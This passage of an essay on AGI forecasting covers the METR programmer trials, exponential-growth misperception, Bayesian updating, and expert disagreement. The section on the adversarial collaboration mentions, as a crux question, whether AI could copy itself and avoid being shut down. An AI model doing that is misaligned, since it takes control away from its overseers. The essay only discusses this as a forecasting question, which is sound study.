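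The polls support Karpathy's description of who uses which tools, but they don't yet support his claim about how those tools affect people's views of AI. None of the polls recorded both which tools a person uses and when that person expects AGI, so nobody knows whether people who only use free chatbots give later dates. His account also can't explain disagreements among people who use the best systems. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra when he complained that it lacked a creative spark. For the Riemann proof, Alpöge used an internal version of Claude that no outsider could have tried on any subscription.

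### Feeling faster and measuring slower

More experience doesn't guarantee better judgment. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to large, well-established open-source projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

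Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

Skilled people could understandably get this wrong. A programmer does each task only once, with AI or without it, so she never sees how long the other way would have taken. Work also feels easier when AI does the typing, and people may not count the minutes they spend waiting for an answer or correcting it.

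The slowdown is now a poor guide to AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers, and reported in February 2026 that tasks took about 18% less time with AI for programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for newcomers. Both confidence intervals included no effect. METR didn't trust the numbers much, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI and left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the true time saving was probably larger.

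The finding about self-assessment holds up better, because a stronger model wouldn't help a programmer see how long a task would have taken without it. This is a good reason to be careful with Anthropic staff's estimate that AI made them about 12 times as productive. First-hand impressions can be wrong in either direction, since the solicitor underrates current AI because of an old chatbot, while METR's programmers overrated the tools they were using.

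### One's own job and everyone else's

People often expect machines to change other people's work more than their own. In a 2015 Pew survey, 65% of Americans thought robots and computers would probably or definitely do much of the work people do within 50 years. Yet 80% of workers thought their own jobs would probably or definitely still exist in their current form. If workers answered the first question as other adults did, at least 45% of them must have believed both. In another Pew survey, published in 2023, 62% of Americans expected AI to have a major effect on workers in general over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major effect on themselves.

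Any one of these people could be right. A hairdresser can reasonably expect AI to transform office work but not hairdressing. But if most jobs change a great deal, most people who expect theirs to be an exception will be wrong.

The same contrast appears on questions unrelated to jobs. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll in which 42% of Americans said AI was good for society and 50% said it was good for them personally. The pattern with jobs may therefore come partly from a general habit of thinking that things are going better for oneself than for everyone else.

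People may also expect their own job to be harder to automate because they know it better. A nurse knows how much of her day she spends calming relatives and noticing that a patient looks wrong, but she may think an accountant just adds up columns of figures. If so, she is underrating the accountant's job more than overrating her own. One test would be to ask her about a job she knows well but doesn't do, such as her husband's. If she expects that job to be hard to automate too, the cause is probably knowledge, but if she makes an exception only for her own, wishful thinking seems more likely.

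In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers predicted that machines would be able to take over their own job later than those of truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons. Ten years later, AI already does part of the work of AI research, but no car can yet drive itself everywhere.

The researchers had a respectable argument for expecting their own job to be among the last automated, even though it looks like special pleading. Once machines can do AI research, they might soon learn to do everything else. A survey could test for bias by asking both surgeons and AI researchers about both jobs. If each group put its own job last, at least one would be wrong, and bias towards one's own occupation would be the likely reason. The researchers' 2016 answers can't settle this alone, because nobody asked surgeons the same question.

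Looking at whole jobs can also hide what is already changing. In a July 2026 poll of 1,106 employed Americans, Epoch AI found that one in five said AI now did all or most of a task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor, most often data analysis. Someone whose own job seems untouched may have stopped sending work to a freelancer, who would describe AI's effect on work quite differently.

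### What specialists notice

Personal tests are still useful because they catch problems that benchmarks miss. METR gave 18 tasks from its first programming trial to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found that none of it was good enough to use as it stood. It often lacked documentation or proper tests of its own, or was hard to read, so someone responsible for the project would have faced hours of repair work. In a larger review published in March 2026, maintainers of several projects said they would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a leading benchmark's tests.

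The Riemann proof raises a similar issue at a far higher level. Lean can verify that each step follows from the last, but mathematicians want to know why the result is true. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, said in March that people prize the problem partly because solving it should require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing fields. Understanding AI reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains such ideas. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, was excited by the result but found it slightly unsatisfying that it came from AI. He noted that no human fully understands the proof yet. If mathematicians find a new idea in the code, that would be better evidence of original thinking than Lean's verification.

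Specialists are best at judging the quality of work in their own field, but they have no special advantage in judging what it implies for other fields. Wang's argument from mathematics becomes shaky when it extends to those other fields.

### Making a personal test informative

A personal test should use a current system, and the tester should record which one. "I tried ChatGPT" could mean a free chat, an old voice mode or an agent that can open files and run programs, and these may perform very differently on the same task.

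It should also include several tasks. Suppose a payroll clerk wants to know whether an AI system gets 90% of her queries right or only 70%. If she asks one question and gets a correct answer, she has learned almost nothing, because the better system is only about 1.3 times as likely to produce it (0.9 ÷ 0.7). Ten correct answers in a row are much more informative:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

The better system is about 12 times as likely to do that. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, so ten versions of the same overtime query won't work. She needs a mix that includes some of the awkward cases that take up most of her time, and she shouldn't choose only questions she expects AI to get wrong.

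Finally, she should set the pass mark before she sees any answers. A fair mark would be the number of queries that a competent colleague gets right with the same information and time, since perfection is too strict if her colleagues make mistakes too. Ideally, somebody else would mark both sets of answers without knowing which came from AI, because she might excuse a mistake by a colleague that she would count against the AI. If she keeps the questions private, she can reuse them when a new model comes out, with less risk that the answers are in its training data.

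If the system passed, she would have good evidence that it can handle payroll queries. She would still know very little about whether it could run the payroll department for a year, and less about when AI will match people across most mental work. Judging that would take similar tests from people in many other jobs.

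## Judging progress from recent memory

A payroll clerk who questions an AI system learns what that system can do that day. To predict when AGI will arrive, she also needs to estimate how fast AI is improving, and people often base that estimate on the last few months. Such estimates were unstable in 2025 and 2026, when many people who follow AI closely moved their predicted dates earlier, then later, then earlier again within about eighteen months.

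### Sooner, later, sooner again

Predicted dates for AGI moved earlier in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) collects predictions from that period. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Amodei said a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two or three years. Kokotajlo and others wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. It reached a very large audience, although they expected a superhuman programmer about a year and a half later than in the scenario.

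The mood reversed in the second half of 2025. In October, Karpathy called AI agents "slop", gave his ten-year estimate and complained that coding models had "so many cognitive deficits", in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. In December, after trying newer agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Both December remarks are about programming, and neither gives a new date for AGI.

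Tens of thousands of programmers had an experience like Karpathy's with Claude Opus 4.5 that December, according to Wiblin's second review, from July 2026. Wiblin himself had spent part of December finishing his explanation of why forecasts had lengthened. He later said it might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

| Forecast | Early 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 | Later in 2026 |
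|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus median for the "first general AI system" | July 2031 | November 2033 | October 2032 |
| Hassabis on AGI | 3 to 5 years away | 5 to 10 years away | About 2030 (in May), then 2028 or 2029 |
| First year in which Wiblin found full automation of AI research plausible | | 2029 | 2028 |

Hassabis's current date for AGI is at least two years earlier than the one he gave in December 2025, when Tom's Guide reported him saying five to ten years. But it is almost the same as his January 2025 estimate of three to five years, which meant 2028 to 2030. These are rounded remarks from interviews, and he may not have meant exactly the same thing each time.

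The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI was 15 months later in July 2026 than at the start of 2025, even though AI could do far more by then. Forecasters had thought AGI was six and a half years away, and a year and a half later they still thought it was more than six years away.

These swings are small compared with a longer shift towards earlier dates. Wiblin cites a 2025 article in which Helen Toner pointed out that Marcus and LeCun used to think an AI that could replace a human worker was decades away, if it was coming at all, but now think it is about ten years away.

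### What evidence came with each swing

Good evidence supported the optimism of early 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its Capabilities Index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were emerging. Epoch AI also reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. But nobody could yet know whether the gains in mathematics and programming would spread to other work.

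Reasoning models had become much better at mathematics, but by late 2025 it was clear that these gains hadn't spread far. The models still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that he had pushed back his forecast for AGI because this seemed to rule out one route to very fast progress.

Other reasons for the pessimism were weaker. In January 2026 Wiblin reported that more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from letting them think longer, and that the world didn't have enough chips for companies to repeat this on the same scale. By July he had withdrawn much of this argument. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found that AI still cost only about 3% as much as a person on METR's tasks. Models were thinking longer largely because people were giving them bigger tasks, which would also take a person longer.

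AI 2027 moved its dates later by one to two years, partly to correct its model, which hadn't allowed for improvements becoming harder to find. This was a good reason to change the forecast, but the correction wasn't new evidence about AI progress. Meanwhile, the Capabilities Index kept rising at its recent pace.

The optimism that followed began with a real change in what programmers could do with agents. Wiblin thinks agents had steadily improved at each step of a job, until it was quicker for programmers to hand over a task than to do it themselves.

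Steady progress can feel like a sudden change. Suppose a programmer has a task that takes her two hours. Explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes one hour, and if the agent fails, she does the task herself. If the agent succeeds 45% of the time, using it takes her 2.1 hours on average (1 + 0.55 × 2). If it succeeds 55% of the time, the average is 1.9 hours. An improvement of only ten percentage points is enough for the agent to start saving her time.

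Wiblin's own forecast changed less than the mood did. He counted five developments in 2026 that pointed to earlier AGI, including useful agents, rising revenue and cheaper long reasoning. A sixth, AI's continued weakness at messy real-world work, pointed to later AGI. METR's time horizons didn't change his view because they had grown about as fast as he expected. He was unsure what to make of a new result in mathematics. Overall, he moved his date about a year earlier but still saw a real chance of a slower path lasting into the mid-2030s.

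### Compared with what?

Suppose the length of task AI can manage doubles every four months and a new model takes the lead every seven weeks. Seven weeks is about 0.4 of a doubling, so each new leader can manage tasks about 1.3 times as long as the last one could:

2^0.4 ≈ 1.3

Someone who tries every new model for two years sees about fifteen of these modest improvements and may think progress is stalling. Someone who tries one model, gives up and comes back two years later sees the same progress as a single 64-fold jump, or six doublings, and may think it is out of control.

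Small steps are also hard to measure. At 14 points a year, the Capabilities Index rises by about two points in seven weeks. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is about three points wide for o1 and about five for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between a new leading model and the previous one may therefore reflect measurement error more than progress.

Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from this kind of comparison. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) quoted a researcher who called it a disappointment "relative to what people were expecting". Wildeford's *GPT-5* compared the model with rivals available at the time. The model was about level with Gemini and Grok on PhD-level science questions and didn't beat Grok 4 on two sets of ARC-AGI puzzles. On FrontierMath it did better than earlier models, but only by as much as the trend predicted.

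GPT-5 looks very different beside GPT-4. Epoch AI reports that its time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, while GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. The second jump was smaller, but it also took less time: about 29 months, compared with 33 for the first. In both periods the horizon doubled roughly every six months. (METR's later suite of tasks puts GPT-5 even further ahead of GPT-4, by a factor of about 60.)

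Epoch AI also found large gains on other tests, but these are less convincing because it looked for well-known benchmarks that the earlier model had struggled with. Those benchmarks are the most likely to show a big improvement.

Old benchmarks have the opposite problem. Alex Wilkins wrote in *New Scientist* that on many of them GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that he named two when asked. One was HumanEval, a programming test on which GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. GPT-5 couldn't have matched the earlier gain of 67 points, because only 33 points were left.

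If we count mistakes instead of correct answers, GPT-5 rather than GPT-4 made the larger improvement on HumanEval. GPT-4 cut the failure rate to a third (from 100% to 33%), and GPT-5 cut it to a fifth (from 33% to 6.6%). But Wilkins's other example, the general knowledge test MMLU, supports his view by either measure. GPT-4 raised the score from 44% to 86%, which cut the mistakes to a quarter, and GPT-5 added only a few points.

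Wildeford and Epoch AI could both be right about GPT-5. But forecasting AGI requires knowing both how much AI improved and how long that took. A small gain over a three-month-old rival and a large gain over a 29-month-old model can reflect the same rate of progress.

### Why growth feels slower than it is

Even people who choose a sensible comparison may misjudge where continued growth would lead. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a fast-growing series of numbers and asked them to predict its value for 1979. Ninety percent gave less than half the correct answer.

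*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes a simple model that fits such answers. People do multiply by a constant factor at each step, but the factor is much too small. If a quantity grows as e^(bx), people continue the series as though the exponent were only a fraction β of its true size, and β is typically below 0.2. Someone with a β of 0.2 who should expect 64-fold growth would expect this much instead:

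64^0.2 ≈ 2.3

As the title says, showing people more of the series doesn't help.

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a follow-up to the 1975 work, found much smaller errors when people saw a falling series instead of a rising one. In AI, the price of a fixed level of ability is a falling series. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles that most people find easy. Wiblin reports that a year later it got the same result for $11 per question.

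*Intuition and exponential growth* reports a pandemic-era experiment in which some people learned that infections were growing by 26% a day and others that they were doubling every three days, which is nearly the same rate. The correct forecast was almost a million cases, but the median answer was 15,000 in the growth-rate group and 256,000 in the doubling-time group. METR reports doubling times, which should therefore help its readers, but only partly, since the doubling-time group's median was still only about a quarter of the correct figure. Logarithmic charts also help. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that people underestimated growth most on ordinary linear charts, especially late in an epidemic.

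People also misremember growth they have just lived through. In March 2020, researchers asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, the guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7%, according to *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. If memories of AI work the same way, people will overrate the models of two years ago and underrate today's.

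None of these experiments was about AI. In most of them, the correct answer assumed that growth would continue, but in real life growth often levels off, so a low answer may partly reflect experience rather than bad arithmetic. The experiments give a good reason to calculate where a trend leads, but they can't show whether the trend will last.

### Extending a burst

People can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a short run of unusually fast progress will continue. When Anthropic's Mythos brought six months of progress in three months, anyone who extended that pace would have expected AGI to arrive in half the time. But over the next two months, as Anthropic improved the model, progress seemed to return to its old rate. Wiblin thinks the jump came from training a much larger model, which companies might do every year or two.

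Three extra months of progress once a year would fall far short of doubling the pace. It would mean 15 months of progress in every 12, which is 25% faster. Three extra months once every two years would make progress about 12% faster.

Wiblin acknowledged that two months is also a short time for judging a return to normal. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's speed had roughly doubled drew on a year of data, so people who in July dismissed Mythos as a one-off may have judged too soon.

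*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A single new model is usually weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, while several years of steady improvement are much stronger evidence. If the finding applies to AI, people will change their minds too much after each release and too little over the whole period.

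Another possible cause is that people give too little weight to what they already believed. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, show that this can make someone less confident in a view after seeing evidence that supports it. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that AGI will arrive by 2035, then sees a result that is 1.5 times as likely if she is right. She should become about 86% sure. If she judged by the new result alone, she would fall to 60%, and her forecasts would keep changing with the latest news instead of settling.

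### When a machine's success stops counting

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Musser writes that after each advance, such as programs that beat people at chess and Go, the field redrew the boundary between machines and people to keep them apart. Someone who redraws the boundary every time will never see progress towards AGI, however much AI improves.

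Yet lowering one's opinion of a test can be reasonable. Before Deep Blue, a person might have thought that a generally intelligent machine had a 90% chance of beating the world chess champion and a narrow one only a 10% chance. By that estimate, a general machine was nine times as likely to win, so a win would have been strong evidence of general intelligence. But Deep Blue won, and it could only play chess. This showed that the 10% was far too low, and a win at chess was no longer good evidence that a machine was general. It could still be good evidence of a person's intelligence, because people can't play by searching through millions of positions.

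Here a machine passed the test without having the broader ability, which showed people that the test was poor. The AI effect is a problem when people dismiss a test only because a machine has passed it. To tell the two cases apart, one can ask what evidence the critic has besides the result, such as failures on closely related tasks, and what would remove the objection. A critic who said in 2024 that the ARC-AGI-1 result didn't count because it cost $4,500 a question should have taken it more seriously when the price fell to $11. A critic who immediately found a different objection had probably already decided that the result didn't count.

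Wiblin's response to OpenAI's geometry result of May 2026 is harder to judge. He didn't change his AGI date, because he already expected models to be very good at mathematics. He said a sudden insight that transformed the whole problem would change his mind. Naming a standard is better than refusing to be impressed without saying what would suffice, but his is demanding, because he acknowledges that most human mathematicians also work methodically with familiar tools.

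AI companies now have a reason to make the opposite mistake and treat a test as decisive only after their model has passed it. Musser thinks the leading AI labs have been trying to erase the old boundary between machines and people.

### How much mind-changing is too much?

A forecaster who changes their mind often may be overreacting, or the news may have changed that often. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a way to check for overreaction without deciding what each piece of news should have meant.

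They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability a forecaster gives to an event. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero when she is certain either way. They measure movement by squaring each change in her probability and adding up the squares. For a forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule, these two quantities are equal on average:

expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

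Two coin tosses show how this works. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

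Now take an invented forecaster who followed the mood of 2025 and 2026. Her probability of AGI by 2035 went from 30% to 60%, down to 25% and up to 65%. Her movement was:

0.30² + 0.35² + 0.40² = 0.09 + 0.1225 + 0.16 ≈ 0.37

She changed her mind a great deal, but her uncertainty rose only slightly, from 0.21 (0.30 × 0.70) to about 0.23 (0.65 × 0.35).

One such path doesn't prove that a forecaster is updating irrationally. If she starts at 30%, a rational forecaster's movement should average 0.21 by the time she knows the answer. Some paths will be well above that, and an average of 0.21 is compatible with movement of 0.37 or more up to 56% of the time. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, her movement would have to reach about 2.5, or around twenty swings of this size, before anyone could reject rational updating with 95% confidence. They suspect that the true threshold is lower, but 0.37 would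 still be far below it.

A pattern across many questions is much stronger evidence. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their probabilities moved 20% more than the drop in their uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to do the same on others, which suggests a lasting habit. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess.

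The test works only if the forecaster gives her uncertainty as well as a date. Between the start of 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus median moved about 2.3 years later and then 1.1 years earlier. The squares of those moves sum to about 6.6. If a forecaster's expected date moved by that much, rational updating requires the variance of her forecast (the square of its standard deviation) to fall by 6.6 on average. If her standard deviation began at ten years, it would need to fall only to about 9.7. The swings in published dates could therefore be reasonable for people with wide forecasts, but not for people who claimed to know the date to within a year or two.

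Asking hundreds of AI forecasters for a probability of AGI by 2035 wouldn't solve the problem either. They are all forecasting one event and reacting to the same model releases, so their forecasts over time are closer to a single path than to hundreds of independent ones. A panel such as LEAP could get a better answer by asking its members for regular updates on many separate questions with fixed deadlines, such as company revenue, the cost of a task or the results of a drug trial. Members whose forecasts moved too much across all of those questions would probably be overreacting to news about AGI as well.

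## Why people who share a definition still disagree

A forecaster can react to every piece of news by the right amount and still disagree with colleagues who use the same definition of AGI. In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only part of the disagreement over dates. They write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The report cites no study for this, and language models drafted most of it, so the claim needs support from elsewhere.

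In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are specific, famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, so there is fairly little room to argue about what the question means. The median expert said 60%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. But Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less.

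Experts who gave high figures often cited DeepMind's claim that it was close to solving one of the problems. Those who gave low figures mostly ignored the claim or dismissed it as company talk. One of them quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025, seventeen months before Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about any of the problems.

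### Two researchers and one milestone

In early 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett both worked at Epoch AI, where Erdil's AI timeline was among the longest on staff and Barnett's was among the shortest. In a recorded conversation, they tried to find out why they disagreed. As a shared milestone, they chose economic growth above 5% a year, roughly twice the recent American rate, for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median estimate for reaching it was about 35 years, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

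They agreed that a breakthrough was most likely in the next few years, because computing power would grow fastest then. Erdil gave a 15% chance that AI would match the human brain by 2030, even though his median estimate was decades later. They also agreed that the models of the time failed in strange ways.

One of Erdil's examples was a puzzle in which one of several numbered files contains a password and the rest are empty. The model is told that opening a file costs money, and that if a file is empty, every lower-numbered file is too. The password must therefore be in the last file. Yet models that were good at advanced mathematics opened files at random.

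Erdil and Barnett disagreed about what such failures meant. Barnett expected AI companies to fix them within a few years. AI had mastered games, then language, then mathematical reasoning in about a decade, and he thought perhaps two or three such abilities remained. Erdil replied that people notice some missing abilities only after AI has gained others, so nobody knows how many are left.

Erdil also pointed out that those three advances had taken roughly a billionfold increase in computing power, or about a thousandfold each:

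1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000,000

He expected only slightly more than another thousandfold increase by 2030, enough for perhaps one more ability. He doubted that this ability would be agency, which he thought mattered most for ordinary work. Agency is the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when something goes wrong.

Barnett attributed much of the disagreement to transfer learning, or how much training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Language models had already shown more transfer than he once expected, and he expected this to continue. Erdil noted that the models had learned an enormous amount of mathematics, yet he had never seen one produce a new definition that a mathematician found interesting. This suggested to him that skill at solving problems doesn't readily lead to originality.

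Erdil said he would change his mind if AI rapidly improved at acting in unfamiliar settings, such as video games with no walkthrough online. ARC-AGI-3 tests something very similar, so by his own standard Astra's results on it should count for a lot. He could still point to the AI-run shop and café, where agents adapted badly when their plans went wrong.

He had also been too pessimistic about revenue, which he considered more informative than mathematics scores. In 2023 he had thought the leading AI companies might take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion, and by the time of the conversation he expected them to reach it in 2028 or 2029. OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed the top of that range by July 2026.

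Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way" if his dates kept moving earlier. The challenge is fair, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should make that revision now. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised his date often enough to show a bias. Some news had also moved his date later, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which he found less impressive than he had expected.

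### The same evidence from different starting odds

Barnett suggested that he and Erdil might have revised their forecasts in the same way from different starting points. Before he studied AI, Erdil would have put growth of 30% a year about 200 years away, while Barnett would have said late this century. Those estimates differ roughly threefold, and so do their later ones for 5% growth. The earlier figures are remembered guesses about a different milestone, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Barnett's suggestion.

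A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one person thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it 5%. They then see a series of results, each four times as likely if AGI is coming by 2040 as if it isn't. Both follow Bayes' rule and multiply their odds by four each time:

| Results seen | Person who starts at 50% | Person who starts at 5% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
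| 0 | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| 1 | 80% | 17% | 63 points |
| 2 | 94% | 46% | 48 points |
| 3 | 98% | 77% | 21 points |
| 4 | over 99% | 93% | 7 points |

The first result widens the gap, although both people respond to it correctly. By the fourth result, they nearly agree. People who start with different odds can therefore disagree while the evidence is limited, but enough strong, independent evidence will lead them to similar estimates.

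The gap closes much more slowly if the two people also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Suppose the second person doubts that tests reveal much about ordinary work, so she thinks each result is only 1.5 times as likely if AGI is coming as if it isn't. Four results would raise her estimate from 5% to 21%.

Answers from the expert panel suggest that people disagree both in their starting odds and about which way the evidence points. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on its ten-point scale. Of the participants who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. People who agree on which way the evidence points should all move in the same direction, wherever they start. Different starting odds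 therefore can't explain the opposite movement, though some of it may be noise, since people rarely answer a survey identically twice.

### Where the odds and the weights come from

People usually base their starting odds on a comparison. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* extrapolates from the current trend in AI. It projects that computing power and research effort will keep growing until at least 2028, leading to systems that can complete projects of several months by themselves. Erdil based his original estimate of 200 years on economic history, which contains no example of 30% growth in a large economy.

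He also argued from evolution. Nearly everyone can pick up a cup or use a fork, which suggests that evolution has refined those skills for a very long time and that they will be hard to reproduce. Chess skill varies far more. Computers needed about 100,000 times as much computing power to play like a world champion as to play like a club player, so evolution probably never refined chess ability. On this argument, AI's success at rare human skills is weak evidence that it will soon match the skills everyone has.

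None of these comparisons is clearly the right one. Economic history includes no machine that could do research, evolution didn't have engineers, and the AI trend covers only a few years.

People also disagree about how much test results reveal about ordinary work. Wiblin counts the gap between tidy and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. In *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a model may write excellent emails but can't easily follow up a discussion with a colleague if it doesn't know what they discussed. People who think companies can easily supply that context will see a high test score as a sign that AGI is near, while those who think context is most of the job will hardly change their forecasts.

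METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, but people also disagree about whether such a speed-up can lead to further ones. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study that supports Ord's doubts about whether there will be enough chips for experiments. It found that the biggest past improvements in AI methods depended on large increases in computing power. The supply of chips matters less if automated researchers can learn more from smaller experiments.

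People who share a definition can also disagree about economic delays, though these matter only for some milestones. Barnett was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would produce growth of 30% a year. Research in Denmark found minimal economic effects up to early 2024. Sarma and colleagues say this is consistent either with slow adoption or with the early stage of a boom, when companies are still reorganising.

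Even people who give similar forecasts may have different reasons for them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panelists attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centers to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to let companies earn much more without hiring more people. The same construction boom is therefore consistent with both doubting and expecting rapid progress. If investment collapsed, the two groups would probably revise their forecasts by very different amounts.

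### Eight weeks of argument

A long discussion should bring people closer to agreement if they disagree mainly because they haven't heard each other's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt at such a discussion in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100.

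Eleven of the participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two specialists. The other eleven were specialists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended these worried specialists. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

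The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the disagreement. Moving someone from 0.12% to 20% takes evidence about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

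The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. A strong one was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But one of their best questions was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%. The much-debated short-term economic effects of AI seemed unlikely to change many minds. Both groups would have learned a lot from knowing whether their own peers later changed their views, which suggests that beliefs about AI are partly social.

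The sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted.

Such arguments are very sensitive to how someone sets them up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe needs ten things to happen, each 50% likely once the earlier ones have happened. Its probability is:

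0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

That is 0.1%. Now suppose instead that *avoiding* a catastrophe needs ten things to go right, each 90% likely. The chance of avoiding it is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The chance of catastrophe is now 65%. Neither list looks absurd, so the choice of which outcome to break into steps can largely determine the estimate. One reader of the institute's summary noticed that the worried group began its account of its own position with the many things that have to go right, and that the sceptics left this out when they described that position.

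We can learn less about AGI dates from this experiment than the size of the disagreement might suggest. The two groups gave almost the same chance, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They differed far more about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their agreement about 2100 also doesn't show that they expected AGI at the same time, since someone who expects it in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2080 could both give 90%.

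The institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so a more typical group might have converged more. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a good debate will settle the date of AGI, since these participants debated for weeks and understood one another but hardly changed their views.

### Who gains from an early or a late date

The groups whose AGI forecasts appear in the news have different incentives, and people often explain an opponent's forecast by what that person stands to gain. But incentives can't explain much of the gap between Erdil and Barnett, who had the same employer and were in broadly the same position.

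People who build AI benefit from predicting that AGI will arrive soon, but they also see systems that nobody else can test. Their companies spend enormous sums in line with these predictions, but Sarma and colleagues warn against counting this spending as independent confirmation. The biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts, and a company may spend mainly because it fears a competitor will build AGI first.

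Critics also have a stake in the answer, since a scientist who has called language models a dead end for years would lose face if they led to AGI. People who warn about AI can become attached to their conclusion too. Another reader of the institute's summary observed that those who warn may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. The comparison is reasonable, though a superforecaster's reputation also depends on not having been badly wrong.

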